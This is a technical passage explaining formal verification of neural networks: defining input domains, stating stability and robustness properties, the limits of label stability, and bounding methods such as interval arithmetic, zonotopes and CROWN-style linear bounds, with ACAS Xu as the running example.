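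Setting the right bounds can take expert knowledge. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) gives the example of Aurora, a neural network that manages internet congestion. An expert in routing has to work out which input values correspond to a given level of congestion.

### Deriving the domain from data

Where expert knowledge is incomplete, developers can try to infer the domain from recorded operation. Christensen and colleagues place a bell-shaped function aᵢ around each recorded state. It equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into a single score for any point x:

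a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x))·(1 − a₂(x))·…·(1 − a_N(x)).

If two recorded states each contribute 0.6 and the others contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A point belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The threshold is set using held-out records so that the domain wrongly excludes at most an agreed share of legitimate inputs. Isolated states have narrower functions than states with close neighbours, which keeps the domain close to the recorded states where data are sparse.

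The method can also use states known to lie outside the domain. It shrinks the functions that contribute most at such a state until the score there falls below a set limit. This is not guaranteed to affect unsafe regions from which nobody has supplied an example.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two preliminary parts of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. One part handles vertical avoidance and the other horizontal. They already knew the correct domain for both, so they could compare it with the derived one. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part, and allowed the method to exclude up to 10 per cent of legitimate inputs.

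More than 99 per cent of the test points that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But it recognised only 59 per cent of the points in the vertical domain and 46 per cent of those in the horizontal one. Large parts of both domains contained no recorded states. Half the test points were recorded states shifted slightly, so the method probably recovered an even smaller share of each domain's volume.

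A simpler alternative is the convex hull, the smallest shape without holes or dents that encloses all the data. It can cover gaps in the data that exist for good reason. When the researchers excluded a region from the vertical domain, the hull wrongly included 55 per cent of the test points from that region. The new method included 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent when it was given other points from the region as examples to exclude.

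Deriving the domain from samples loses part of what the stability criterion was meant to add. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, a domain derived this way reflects where the data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It includes any unsafe conditions in the records and leaves out legitimate conditions that never occurred in them. If nobody had recorded an input to the example network between 0.45 and 0.55, a derived domain would probably omit that range. The spike lies in that range, so the proof would succeed without covering it.

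A proof over a derived domain covers infinitely many inputs between the recorded ones, which testing the records does not. But if the data collection missed some conditions, the proof may miss them too. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the derived domain as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case, alongside expert knowledge.

### Images

For images, the simplest box allows every pixel to take any value. With 28 by 28 greyscale pixels and 256 levels, this box contains about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images, and nearly all of them look like television static.

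*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes using a tool to search this space for counterexamples in networks that classified handwritten digits. The property being checked required a network's confidence to exceed a threshold whenever it chose a particular digit. The counterexamples were often random noise. When the researchers tied the inputs to an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, the counterexamples made more sense as digits.

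A common alternative to the full box starts from a given image and allows limited changes to it. In ISO/IEC's example, a picture of a car must keep its label under any rotation of up to 5 degrees. The proof then covers only the chosen images and the listed changes, so it leaves out fog unless someone thought to list it. Allowing a little noise in each pixel covers even less. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) points out that the resulting region is tiny, whereas the images of one class can spread across the input space in an irregular shape.

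*Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow, 2019) proposes defining global robustness through a generative model, a network g that turns a short list of numbers z, a point in the latent space, into an image. If f is the classifier, a tool can check f(g(z)) for every z in a region of the latent space. The latent space has far fewer dimensions than the pixel space, and the check mostly excludes noise images.

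A check that uses a generative model can still be local, however. One set of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* joins a generative model to a classifier of handwritten digits. The generative model takes a digit and a point in latent space that describes a kind of distortion, then produces the distorted digit. Each problem fixes one digit and covers a ball of distortions, so a proof applies only to that digit.

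The proof also depends on how well the generated images match real ones. If the generative model never produces a 7 with a crossbar, the proof does not cover 7s written that way.

*VeriFlow* (2024) defines the domain explicitly with a flow model, an invertible generative model that calculates how typical each image is. In one experiment, the domain was the most typical 1 per cent of images. Without the flow model, the counterexamples were noise that did not resemble even unusual digits, although the classifier was highly confident about them.

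This domain contains 1 per cent of the flow model's probability, so if the model describes real digits accurately, a proof over it doesn't cover about 99 of every 100 real digits. Raising the share would include more real digits, but also stranger ones, on which the property is more likely to fail.

Developers can also define the domain with a simulator's parameters, such as camera height, time of day and distance to the object. These have physical meaning, so developers can set bounds on them, as in the ACAS Xu box. The verification tool then also has to analyse how the simulator turns the parameters into an image, and developers can train a second network to imitate that step. The resulting proof depends on how closely the simulator resembles the real world and how closely the second network imitates the simulator.

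### Text

Attributes of text are often not numerical. ISO/IEC suggest maximum sentence length as one attribute, since every sentence has a limited length even though there are infinitely many possible sentences. A language-processing network usually reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. If the list has 50,000 tokens and each input has at most 20, the domain is finite but has about 10⁹⁴ members, most of them gibberish.

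A more practical domain consists of all the variants of a given sentence that can be made using a list of permitted replacements for each word. A sentence of 20 words with five options per word has 5²⁰ variants, or about 95 trillion. The proof depends on whether the replacements preserve the expected answer. Replacing "hot" with "warm" is reasonable in a weather report, but it turns "a hot topic" into nonsense.

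The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and a tool can check a box around those numbers. As with the shortcut for yes-or-no inputs, most points in the box correspond to no token, so a counterexample found there may not correspond to any sentence that somebody could type.

### The dispute over open-ended systems

Each of these networks has a limited task. Researchers disagree about whether formal guarantees can extend to general-purpose AI systems, which may face almost any situation.

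*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model largely serves as the domain statement, because it determines which situations the proof covers.

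Andrew Dickson disputes this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof concerns symbols and not the physical world, so developers can at best hope for guarantees about rough approximations of what a system will do over short periods. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, replied to such objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), arguing that a useful guarantee does not require a complete model of the world.

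A language model with a fixed set of tokens and a maximum input length has a finite domain that can be stated in one line. It is harder to specify how the model should behave across that domain. A stability criterion needs regions where the expected answers are known to be similar, and nobody has identified such regions for arbitrary requests. When a system acts in the world, whether an output is acceptable also depends on circumstances that the input may not include.

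Work on much simpler systems partly supports Dickson's doubts. Cordeiro and colleagues note that most applications have no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet in use, and that specifications usually approximate them with small regions around the training examples. If this is already a problem for photographs, a model of everything a general assistant might affect will be far harder to justify.

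Ammann's point is strongest where a developer can restrict the task. The ACAS Xu domain, for example, reduces an encounter to five numbers, and proofs over that domain are useful even though it is not a complete model of aviation. But this example supports guarantees for narrow components of a system, and does not show whether anyone can build an adequate world model for an open-ended system.

### Checking inputs during operation

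A proof over a domain does not apply to inputs outside it, so the deployed system has to check that each input is in the domain before relying on the proof. It also needs a fallback for inputs that fail the check, such as a simpler controller or a human operator.

Checking that a point lies inside the ACAS Xu box takes ten comparisons, two for each input. The check should use the numbers that reach the network, because the proof covers those. It can miss a scaling error, since wrongly scaled numbers may still lie inside the box.

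Some systems instead move an out-of-range input to the nearest bound. In the encounter that starts at 87,472 feet, the network would receive 60,760 feet. The proof would then apply to the network's output, but that output would be for an intruder much closer than the real one. The developer would need a separate argument that this substitution is safe.

The score that Christensen and colleagues derive from data can also serve as a check during operation. It declines gradually as conditions move away from the recorded ones, so the system can give a warning before it leaves the domain. With their setting of 10 per cent, though, the check could reject up to one in ten legitimate inputs, and so trigger the fallback regularly, even if conditions had not changed since the data were collected.

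For images, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) describes using a generative model to estimate how likely inputs are under the training distribution and reject unlikely ones. To match a proof, this check has to use the same boundary as the proof's domain. A flow model makes this fairly simple because it assigns a value to every image.

If a generative model g turns ten numbers into an image of 784 pixels, its outputs form a thin surface in the space of all images, and a real photograph will almost never lie exactly on it. A proof about f(g(z)) therefore applies to almost no real photograph unless the domain also includes a margin around the generated images. Domains built from word replacements have a similar problem, because a sentence a user types is unlikely to be a listed variant of one that somebody has already verified.

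## Stating the output space and the property

Even with a precisely stated domain, whether a network meets a stability criterion depends on which output the criterion covers and how much that output may vary.

### Where to read the output

A classifier computes scores, and later steps may turn these into probabilities, a label and finally an action. The scores below are made up for illustration. They follow the ACAS Xu rule of selecting the advisory with the lowest score. The other three advisories have much higher scores throughout.

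| | Score for clear of conflict | Score for weak left | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, first input | 20 | 400 | clear of conflict |
| Case A, second input | 220 | 600 | clear of conflict |
| Case B, first input | 20.0 | 20.1 | clear of conflict |
| Case B, second input | 20.1 | 20.0 | weak left |

With a tolerance of δ = 50 on the scores, case A fails because the scores rise by 200, although the advisory stays the same. Case B passes because the scores move by only 0.1, although the advisory changes to a turn.

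MathWorks suggests applying the definitions to the scores, since a classifier can have boundaries between its labels without being vulnerable to adversarial inputs. But Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that a bound on the scores does not capture what people want from a classifier, which is a label that stays the same.

The two readings are related, however, because if no score moves by more than δ, the gap between the winning score and any other shrinks by at most 2δ. With δ = 50, an advisory that leads by more than 100 will still lead after the change, but the bound does not guarantee this for smaller leads.

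MathWorks ran both checks on one ACAS Xu network, after cutting its domain into 248,832 equal boxes. The score check gave a single bound for all the boxes, showing that the scores of two inputs in the same box never differ by more than about 205,590. Whether that is acceptable depends on the requirement, and the true maximum may be much smaller. The label check proved that the advisory stays the same throughout each of 88,334 boxes (35.5 per cent) and left the rest undecided.

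Probabilities behave differently again. Many classifiers compute them with the softmax function, which turns scores z₁, …, zₙ into

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)),

where the highest score wins. Adding 100 to every score changes no probability. If the scores of a two-class network go from (10, 0) to (20, 0), the probability of the first class rises by only 0.00005, but if they go from (0, 0) to (1, 0), it rises from 0.50 to 0.73. A fixed tolerance on the probability is thus strict near a tie and lenient far from one.

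For a controller, the action is often what matters. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic conditions should not lead to drastically different commands. One could likewise read the ACAS Xu output as a turn rate, with left turns positive and clear of conflict as 0. The change from weak left to strong left is then 1.5 degrees per second, and the change from strong left to strong right is 6. A tolerance of 1.5 allows only the first, whereas a criterion on the label treats both as violations.

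If software modifies the network's output, for example by holding each advisory for a few seconds, a criterion on the action has to include that software.

A criterion on the label also needs a rule for ties. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) gives a tie to the class listed first, so every input has exactly one label.

### The main forms of the property

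In the following statements, f(x) is the output, c(x) the label and ‖x − x′‖ the distance between two inputs. D is the domain and R is a region inside it.

- One decision in a region: for every x in R, c(x) = k, where k is a given label.
- Stability around a given input x₀: for every x in D, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ.
- Stability for every pair: for every x and every x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.
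- Largest stable region: find the largest r such that, for every x in D, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r, then |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ.

The form for pairs requires the local form to hold at every x₀ in D. It relates two runs of the network, so it needs its own methods. If the network has several outputs, the statement must also specify which ones it covers. Fukuda and colleagues state the property for one chosen output, so a claim about all five ACAS Xu scores takes five statements, each of which can have its own δ.

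ISO/IEC call the last form open-ended. The others are closed-ended, meaning they have a yes-or-no answer. With x₀ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the example network's output at x₀ is 0.06, so the output may range from 0.01 to 0.11. It stays in this range as x decreases to 0.05, but as x increases it leaves the range just after the spike begins, at about x = 0.5001. The largest r is therefore about 0.2001, compared with 0.25 without the spike.

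Each output in this region is within 0.05 of the output at the centre, but two inputs can have outputs up to 0.09 apart. A developer who needs the tolerance to hold between any two inputs has to specify this or halve δ.

With more than one input, "largest" needs a definition too. Suppose a network with two inputs, each at least 0, is stable exactly where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Neither the box from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.1) nor the box from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) can grow in either direction without leaving the stable area. The second has the larger area, but the first allows more variation in x₁. An open-ended result becomes a criterion only when someone sets a minimum size for the region.

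The notation in a source does not show which form it uses. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) gives two definitions of global robustness, one using ε for the limit on the output and the other using δ for the limit on the input. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use δ for a level of confidence. The survey concludes that the field still lacks a precise definition of global robustness.

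### Measuring the size of a change

The distance ‖x − x′‖ depends on the choice of norm, which is a rule for combining the changes in the separate inputs into one number. If each of the five ACAS Xu inputs changes by 0.01 on the rescaled axes, the distance is:

- 0.01 under the maximum norm (ℓ∞), which takes the largest single change;
- about 0.022 under the Euclidean norm (ℓ₂), which takes the straight-line distance;
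- 0.05 under the sum norm (ℓ₁), which adds the changes up.

A criterion with ε = 0.01 covers this combined change only under the maximum norm. Under the Euclidean norm, if all five inputs change equally, each can change by only about 0.0045. The difference grows with the number of inputs. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.01 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.28.

The maximum norm suits independent errors in each sensor. MathWorks uses it because the inputs within ε of a point form a box, and boxes fit together without gaps or overlaps.

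A single ε makes little sense for inputs in different units. With ε = 1 in physical units, the ACAS Xu distance could change by one foot and the angle to the intruder by one radian, or 57 degrees. MathWorks therefore allows a scale factor ωᵢ for each input, making the condition |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / ωᵢ ≤ ε. Rescaled inputs have such factors built in. On the rescaled ACAS Xu axes, an ε of 0.01 allows changes of about 600 feet in distance, 11 feet per second in ownship speed and 12 feet per second in intruder speed. Whoever chose the scaling for training therefore also chose the tolerances, probably without thinking about sensor errors.

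*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) gives each attribute its own tolerance εᵢ. For a categorical attribute, such as job type, the distance is 0 if the two values are equal and 1 if they differ, so a tolerance of 0.5 requires equal values and a tolerance of 1 lets the category change freely. The same notation can express a fairness property, in which the label must stay the same when two inputs differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and are close in the others.

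Norms describe some input changes poorly. Brightening an image adds the same amount to every pixel, which can move the image a large distance even though it looks almost the same. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe such a change as a function P(x, t) that alters the input x by an amount t. The property then covers every x and every t in a stated range, such as all brightness shifts up to 0.1, but not the other images at the same distance.

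### Why a label cannot be stable everywhere

When the label replaces the output in the form for pairs, the property requires that c(x) = c(x′) for every x and x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. On a box-shaped domain, only a constant classifier can meet this requirement.

Suppose any two inputs within ε of each other must have the same label. The straight line between any two inputs a and b can be divided into steps no longer than ε. The label must stay the same at each step, so a and b have the same label. For example, 102 steps of 600 feet cover the whole ACAS Xu distance range. If a network outputs strong left at one end and clear of conflict at the other, the advisory must change in at least one of those steps.

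If D is connected, meaning that it does not fall into separate pieces, a weaker requirement also forces all inputs in D to have the same label. It is enough that every input x has some distance r(x) > 0, however small, within which all inputs in D share its label.

1. Pick an input a, and let A be the set of all inputs in D with the same label as a.
2. Every input in A has some room around it that also belongs to A. In topology, such a set is called open in D.
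3. Every input outside A likewise has room around it in which the label differs from that of a. The inputs outside A therefore form an open set too.
4. A connected domain cannot consist of two non-empty open sets that do not overlap. Since A contains a, there can be no inputs outside it.

The classifier is therefore constant on D. Any classifier that uses two labels on D must have inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the label, however well it is trained.

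The argument does not extend to scores, because equality carries over from step to step but small differences add up. If a score changes by at most 0.05 at each step, it may have moved by 5 after 100 steps. A useful network can therefore satisfy the form for pairs on its scores.

The argument also fails if the domain consists of pieces more than ε apart. According to Athavale and colleagues, two earlier methods for checking fairness rely on such gaps. They compare only inputs with identical categorical attributes, so the label can change between categories but never because of a continuous attribute alone. This restriction rules out most networks that use sensor readings.

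### Ways to deal with the boundary

The simplest remedy is to apply the label criterion only to regions with one expected answer. A developer who knows that distant, slow intruders call for no action can require "clear of conflict" throughout that region and make no claim about the boundary elsewhere. The criterion then does not cover inputs between these regions, including the encounters where the right advisory is hardest to determine.

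Another remedy exempts a band around the boundary. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add a label ⊥ for inputs that the network does not classify. They call a network globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other have the same label or at least one is labelled ⊥. Inputs assigned to different classes must therefore be more than ε apart.

Their construction uses an upper bound Kᵢ on how fast each score can change per unit of input. If class j has the highest score, the score for ⊥ is the largest value, over the other classes i, of

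yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε/2.

The added term allows for the worst case, in which the winning score falls and its rival rises as fast as the slope bounds allow over a distance of ε/2. For example, take a network on the interval from 0 to 1 with scores x and 1 − x, so both slopes have size 1. With ε = 0.1, the added term is 0.1, and the network declines to answer between 0.45 and 0.55, which is 10 per cent of the domain. If the developer could establish only a slope bound of 3 for each score, the network would decline between 0.35 and 0.65, or 30 per cent, although the scores would be the same.

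A network that always declines satisfies this definition, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore report how often a network gives a correct answer that it can also certify. Their network did so for 63 per cent of images of handwritten digits at a Euclidean distance of 1.58, a result they describe as better than all earlier methods. It declined or was wrong on the rest.

*Beyond Robustness* (2021) points out that any classifier can be converted in this way after training. The converted classifier keeps its original answer in a region where someone has proved stability and returns ⊥ everywhere else. Its usefulness depends on what that region contains. In the check by MathWorks, the label was "clear of conflict" in every box with a proved label, so converting that network using those proofs would produce a collision-avoidance system that never orders a turn.

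The third remedy requires stability only where the network is confident. Athavale and colleagues define confidence, conf(x), as the highest softmax probability. A network meets their property for a threshold κ and tolerances ε if, for every x and x′ in the domain:

if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every attribute i, and conf(x) > κ, then c(x) = c(x′).

For categorical attributes, the 0-or-1 distance replaces |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|. The network may change its label near a boundary, provided its confidence there is low. In a two-class network, the winning class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a threshold of κ = 0.5 exempts only exact ties, and again only a constant classifier satisfies the property.

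Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the top class's lead over the runner-up in raw scores. This lead is equivalent to softmax probability for two classes but not for more. A lead of 2 gives a softmax probability of 0.88 with two classes, but only 0.65 with five if the other four have equal scores. Their property also has an open-ended form, in which the goal is to find the smallest lead above which no permitted change can alter the label.

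They also define a version that forbids only certain label changes. It might allow the label for a picture of a dog to change to cat but not to truck. An ACAS Xu criterion could similarly forbid a change from strong left to strong right but allow one from strong left to weak left. A network with several labels can meet this criterion even without a confidence threshold, as long as inputs with other advisories separate the strong left and strong right regions by more than ε.

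The 2024 definition requires the network to be confident only on the first input. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider this too strict for some uses and propose a symmetric version, which applies only if confidence exceeds the threshold on both inputs. Their example is a network whose two scores are x and 0. Its confidence is at least 0.75 when x is at least 1.0986 (ln 3) or at most −1.0986. With ε = 1.5, the symmetric version holds, because confident inputs with different labels are at least 2.197 apart. The original version fails because the input 1.1 has a confident label, while the input −0.4, exactly 1.5 away, has the other label with a confidence of about 0.60.

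The symmetric version is appropriate if the system rejects answers below the threshold, for example by passing them to a person. It is then the same as the definition by Leino and colleagues, with every rejected answer counted as ⊥. If the system acts on every answer, the symmetric version allows a correct, high-confidence label to change to a wrong, low-confidence one.

Both versions are easier to satisfy if a network is rarely confident. If its confidence never exceeds κ, the condition never applies and the network passes vacuously, even if it is stable nowhere. A developer can cause this without changing any predicted label. Suppose a two-class network's scores differ by at most 10. Dividing both scores by 10 reduces the largest difference to 1, which limits the confidence to about 0.73. With κ = 0.75, the network then passes automatically.

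This may have happened in one published example. Athavale and colleagues state that their credit-risk network is robust at all input distances for a confidence of at least 0.75. If any input reached that confidence, robustness at all distances would require every other input to have the same label. But the network uses both labels, since they found counterexamples at lower thresholds. So either no input reaches this confidence or the claim holds only for the distances they tested, which went up to 1.0.

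They recognise the problem of vacuous passes but argue that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway. They leave the problem to the separate field of calibration, which tries to match a network's confidence to its accuracy. A simpler safeguard is to state how many inputs exceed the threshold, so that readers can see, for example, that a criterion with κ = 0.75 applies to only 2 per cent of a representative sample.

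### Stability and correctness

A network that gives the same output for every input is stable even if that output is wrong, so stability is evidence of correctness only when the expected output is known. ISO/IEC say this knowledge can come from the developer, simulation or a solver.

When the output is a label, the network is right everywhere in a region if it is right at one input there and both its label and the correct label are constant across the region. For a numerical output, suppose the output in a region stays within δ of its value at x₀, the correct value stays within γ of its own value at x₀, and the network's error at x₀ is e. The error anywhere in the region is then at most δ + γ + e. With δ = 0.05, γ = 0.02 and e = 0.01, it is at most 0.08.

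Requiring stability where the correct answer changes forces the network to make errors. If the correct values at two inputs differ by 1 and the criterion keeps the outputs within 0.1 of each other, the two errors add up to at least 0.9, so one of them is at least 0.45.

MathWorks includes correctness in its definition of global robustness. For any two inputs within ε of each other, the network's output at one must be within δ of the correct value at the other. Since an input is also within ε of itself, this implies that the correct values at the two inputs differ by at most 2δ. Even a perfect network would fail the definition if they differed by more.

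Chaotic systems pose the same difficulty, because tiny differences in the starting point grow rapidly. A simple example is to double a number, keep only the part after the decimal point, and repeat. After twelve rounds, a starting value of 0 still gives 0, while 0.0001 gives 0.4096. A network that predicts the twelfth result correctly must therefore give very different outputs for these nearly identical inputs. A network that met a criterion with ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05 would be wrong by at least 0.18 on one of them.

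ISO/IEC recommend using a stability property for domains where the expected behaviour is regular, and advise against it for chaotic systems, where it is not relevant. They add that the property can still be used to compare networks when it is hard to establish that the domain is regular. Such a comparison needs care, because on a chaotic system the more stable network may well be less accurate.

### Comparing models

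For an accurate comparison between models, ISO/IEC set three conditions:

- the networks perform the same task;
- the criterion covers the same domain;
- the criterion proves the same objective.

Two of the 45 ACAS Xu networks do not perform exactly the same task, because the right advisory can depend on the previous one. Two developers can also use different domains without noticing if one works in physical units and the other with rescaled inputs.

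The condition about the objective is the easiest to break. Two networks can assign identical labels even though one's scores are ten times as large. A tolerance of δ = 50 is then ten times as strict for that network, and the smallest safe lead in Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's open-ended form is ten times as large. A fair comparison uses the labels or puts both sets of scores on a common scale.

Even when all three conditions hold, a constant network will rank first on stability alone, so the comparison also needs a measure of accuracy. Undecided results make the comparison harder to interpret. If a tool proves stability on 60 per cent of the domain for one network and 40 per cent for another, the first may be more stable or just easier to analyse.

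### A complete criterion for an ACAS Xu network

The following criterion uses the region of property 1 but judges the advisory instead of a single score.

- Network: the one for the previous advisory clear of conflict and the longest of the nine times until loss of vertical separation.
- Domain: distance from 55,947.691 to 60,760 feet, both angles from −π to π radians, ownship speed from 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speed from 0 to 60 feet per second, in every combination, with the scaling from training.
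- Output value space: the advisory with the lowest score. A tie for the lowest score counts as a violation.
- Property: for every input in the domain, the advisory is clear of conflict.
- Expected answer: the developer has confirmed from a source other than the network, such as the original lookup table, that clear of conflict is right throughout the domain.
- Decision: a proof from a sound method means that the network meets the criterion, and a counterexample means that it does not. After any other outcome, the question stays open.

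Leaving out any one part changes the claim or makes it ambiguous:

| Part left out | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Network | A reader may take a proof for one network as a proof for all 45. |
| Bounds of the domain | "Distant" could start at 56,000 feet or at 58,000. A counterexample at 57,000 feet would count in one case and not in the other. |
| Scaling | A tool could verify the wrong range of speeds and still return a valid proof. |
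| Output value space | "The output is stable" could refer to the scores, which may vary widely while the advisory stays the same. |
| Tie rule | An input with equal lowest scores for clear of conflict and weak left could count as a pass or a violation. |
| Property | The criterion might forbid every change of advisory, or only a change from a left turn to a right turn. |
| The words "for every input" | Ten thousand random inputs without a failure could pass as sufficient evidence. |
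| Expected answer | If the property required only the same advisory throughout, a network that always ordered a strong left turn would pass. If it named clear of conflict without confirmation, a proof could certify a wrong advisory. |
| Decision | Someone could report a check that ran out of time as a pass, because it found no counterexample. |

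## Proving a property for one region

Most tools break the task of checking a property into region queries. A region query is the question of whether the property holds for every input in one box-shaped part of the domain. Methods for answering it range from quick calculations that are often inconclusive to exact searches that can take days.

### From a property to a region query

One property to check is whether the example network's output stays at or below 0.7 for every input from 0.500 to 0.510, the interval that contains the spike. It does, since the output there ranges from 0.100 to 0.601. A graph would show this for a network with one input variable, but there is no such graph for five variables or five thousand, so a tool has to compute the answer from the weights.

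Other properties fit the same form. For stability around a given input x₀, the tool runs the network once at x₀, then checks that the output stays between f(x₀) − δ and f(x₀) + δ throughout the region. If an ACAS Xu advisory must be "clear of conflict" throughout a region, the tool subtracts the score for "clear of conflict" from each of the other four scores and checks that all four differences stay above zero. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) expresses each basic query as F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, where F includes the network and any arithmetic that follows it.

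Many tools search for a counterexample instead. In the file format of the annual verification competition, a specification describes the counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means the property is true and "satisfiable" means it is false.

### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method carries a lowest and a highest value through the network, layer by layer. To add two intervals, it adds their lower ends and their upper ends. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the ends, and a ReLU turns any negative end into zero. For the example network and inputs from 0.500 to 0.510, this gives:

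| Unit | Total before the ReLU | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0.500 to 0.510 | 0.100 to 0.102 |
| ReLU(x − 0.500) | 0 to 0.010 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(x − 0.505) | −0.005 to 0.005 | −1 to 0 |
| ReLU(x − 0.510) | −0.010 to 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to a range of −0.900 to 1.102. This contains the true range but is far too wide to prove that the output stays at or below 0.7. The upper end combines a contribution of 1 from the second unit, which requires x = 0.510, with a contribution of 0 from the third, which requires x to be 0.505 or less. No single input meets both requirements, but the intervals do not record that the two units depend on the same x.

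Interval arithmetic is the simplest case of abstract interpretation, in which a tool encloses an infinite set of inputs in a simple shape and computes a new shape after each layer of the network. Each shape must contain every value the network can produce at that layer from those inputs. The method is therefore sound, meaning that if the final shape satisfies the property, so does every actual output. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that many verifiers try intervals first because they need very little computation, and use shapes that need more only if intervals fail.

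### Zonotopes

A zonotope preserves the dependence between units by writing each unit's value in terms of shared variables. In the example, x = 0.505 + 0.005e₁, where e₁ can be any number from −1 to 1. The first two units are active throughout the region and the fourth outputs zero throughout, so all three have exact formulas. The third is undecided, meaning its total is negative for some inputs in the region and positive for others.

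For an undecided unit with a total h between l < 0 and u > 0, Singh and colleagues describe a common approximation:

ReLU(h) = λh + μ/2 + (μ/2)·e₂, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −l·u/(u − l).

The new variable e₂, also between −1 and 1, stands for the approximation error. Here l = −0.005 and u = 0.005, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.0025. The output becomes

f = (0.101 + 0.001e₁) + (0.5 + 0.5e₁) − (0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂) = 0.351 + 0.001e₁ − 0.25e₂.

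The two terms in 0.5e₁ cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The resulting range is 0.100 to 0.602, which proves the property, but the method needs one extra variable for every undecided unit.

### Linear bounds and the choice of slope

Linear bound propagation places each undecided unit between two straight lines. It is the basis of CROWN, of the nearly identical DeepPoly and of the verifier α,β-CROWN. For a total h between l and u, the lines are

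αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u·(h − l)/(u − l),

where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and no straight line can be tighter. The lower line leaves a choice.

The third unit of the example network has a negative weight, so an upper limit on the output needs the unit's lower line:

f(x) ≤ 0.2x + 100·(x − 0.500) − 200α·(x − 0.505).

The right-hand side is linear in x, so it is highest at one end of the region. It equals 0.1 + α at x = 0.500 and 1.102 − α at x = 0.510.

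| Slope α | Value at 0.500 | Value at 0.510 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1.102 | 1.102 |
| 1 | 1.100 | 0.102 | 1.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.602 |
| 0.501 | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0.601 |

All four limits are valid, but only the last two prove that the output stays at or below 0.7, and the last is exact. A common rule is to choose whichever of the slopes 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Here the areas are equal, and neither slope proves the 0.7 limit. α,β-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the final limit, and the α in its name refers to this adjustment. Every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so stopping the optimisation early may leave the limit looser but still valid.

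The lower limit needs the upper line, which has no free slope. It gives f(x) ≥ 0.2x and therefore 0.100, which is exact.

In a deeper network, the tool works backwards from the output:

1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's units.
2. It replaces each undecided unit by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight and on which limit it is computing.
3. It writes the totals in terms of the units one layer earlier, and repeats the replacement.
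4. When only the inputs remain, it sets each input to whichever end of its range gives the extreme value.

Step 2 needs l and u for each unit, which the tool can get by running the same procedure on the earlier layers. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The method also has lines for functions such as sines and products, so F can include the physics of a controlled machine.

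Where the tool does its subtraction can matter as much as the choice of shape. Singh and colleagues work through a small classifier with two inputs and the scores

o₀ = z₁ + z₂ + 0.5 and o₁ = 2z₁ − z₂ − 1, where z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The first score, o₀, must stay higher than the second, o₁, for every input within 0.3 of (0.3, 0.4) on each axis. Interval arithmetic puts o₀ between 0.6 and 2.3 and o₁ between −1.3 and 1.6. These ranges overlap, so comparing them doesn't prove the property. Singh and colleagues prove it by bounding the difference o₀ − o₁ directly, which is at least 0.11 with zonotopes and at least 0.2 with linear bounds. Bounding the difference also gives a proof with intervals in this case. The difference is 1.5 − z₁ + 2z₂, which is at least 0.2 because z₁ is at most 1.3 and z₂ is at least 0.

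No choice of slope helps if the looseness comes from the upper lines. Take

g(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y), with x and y both between −1 and 1.

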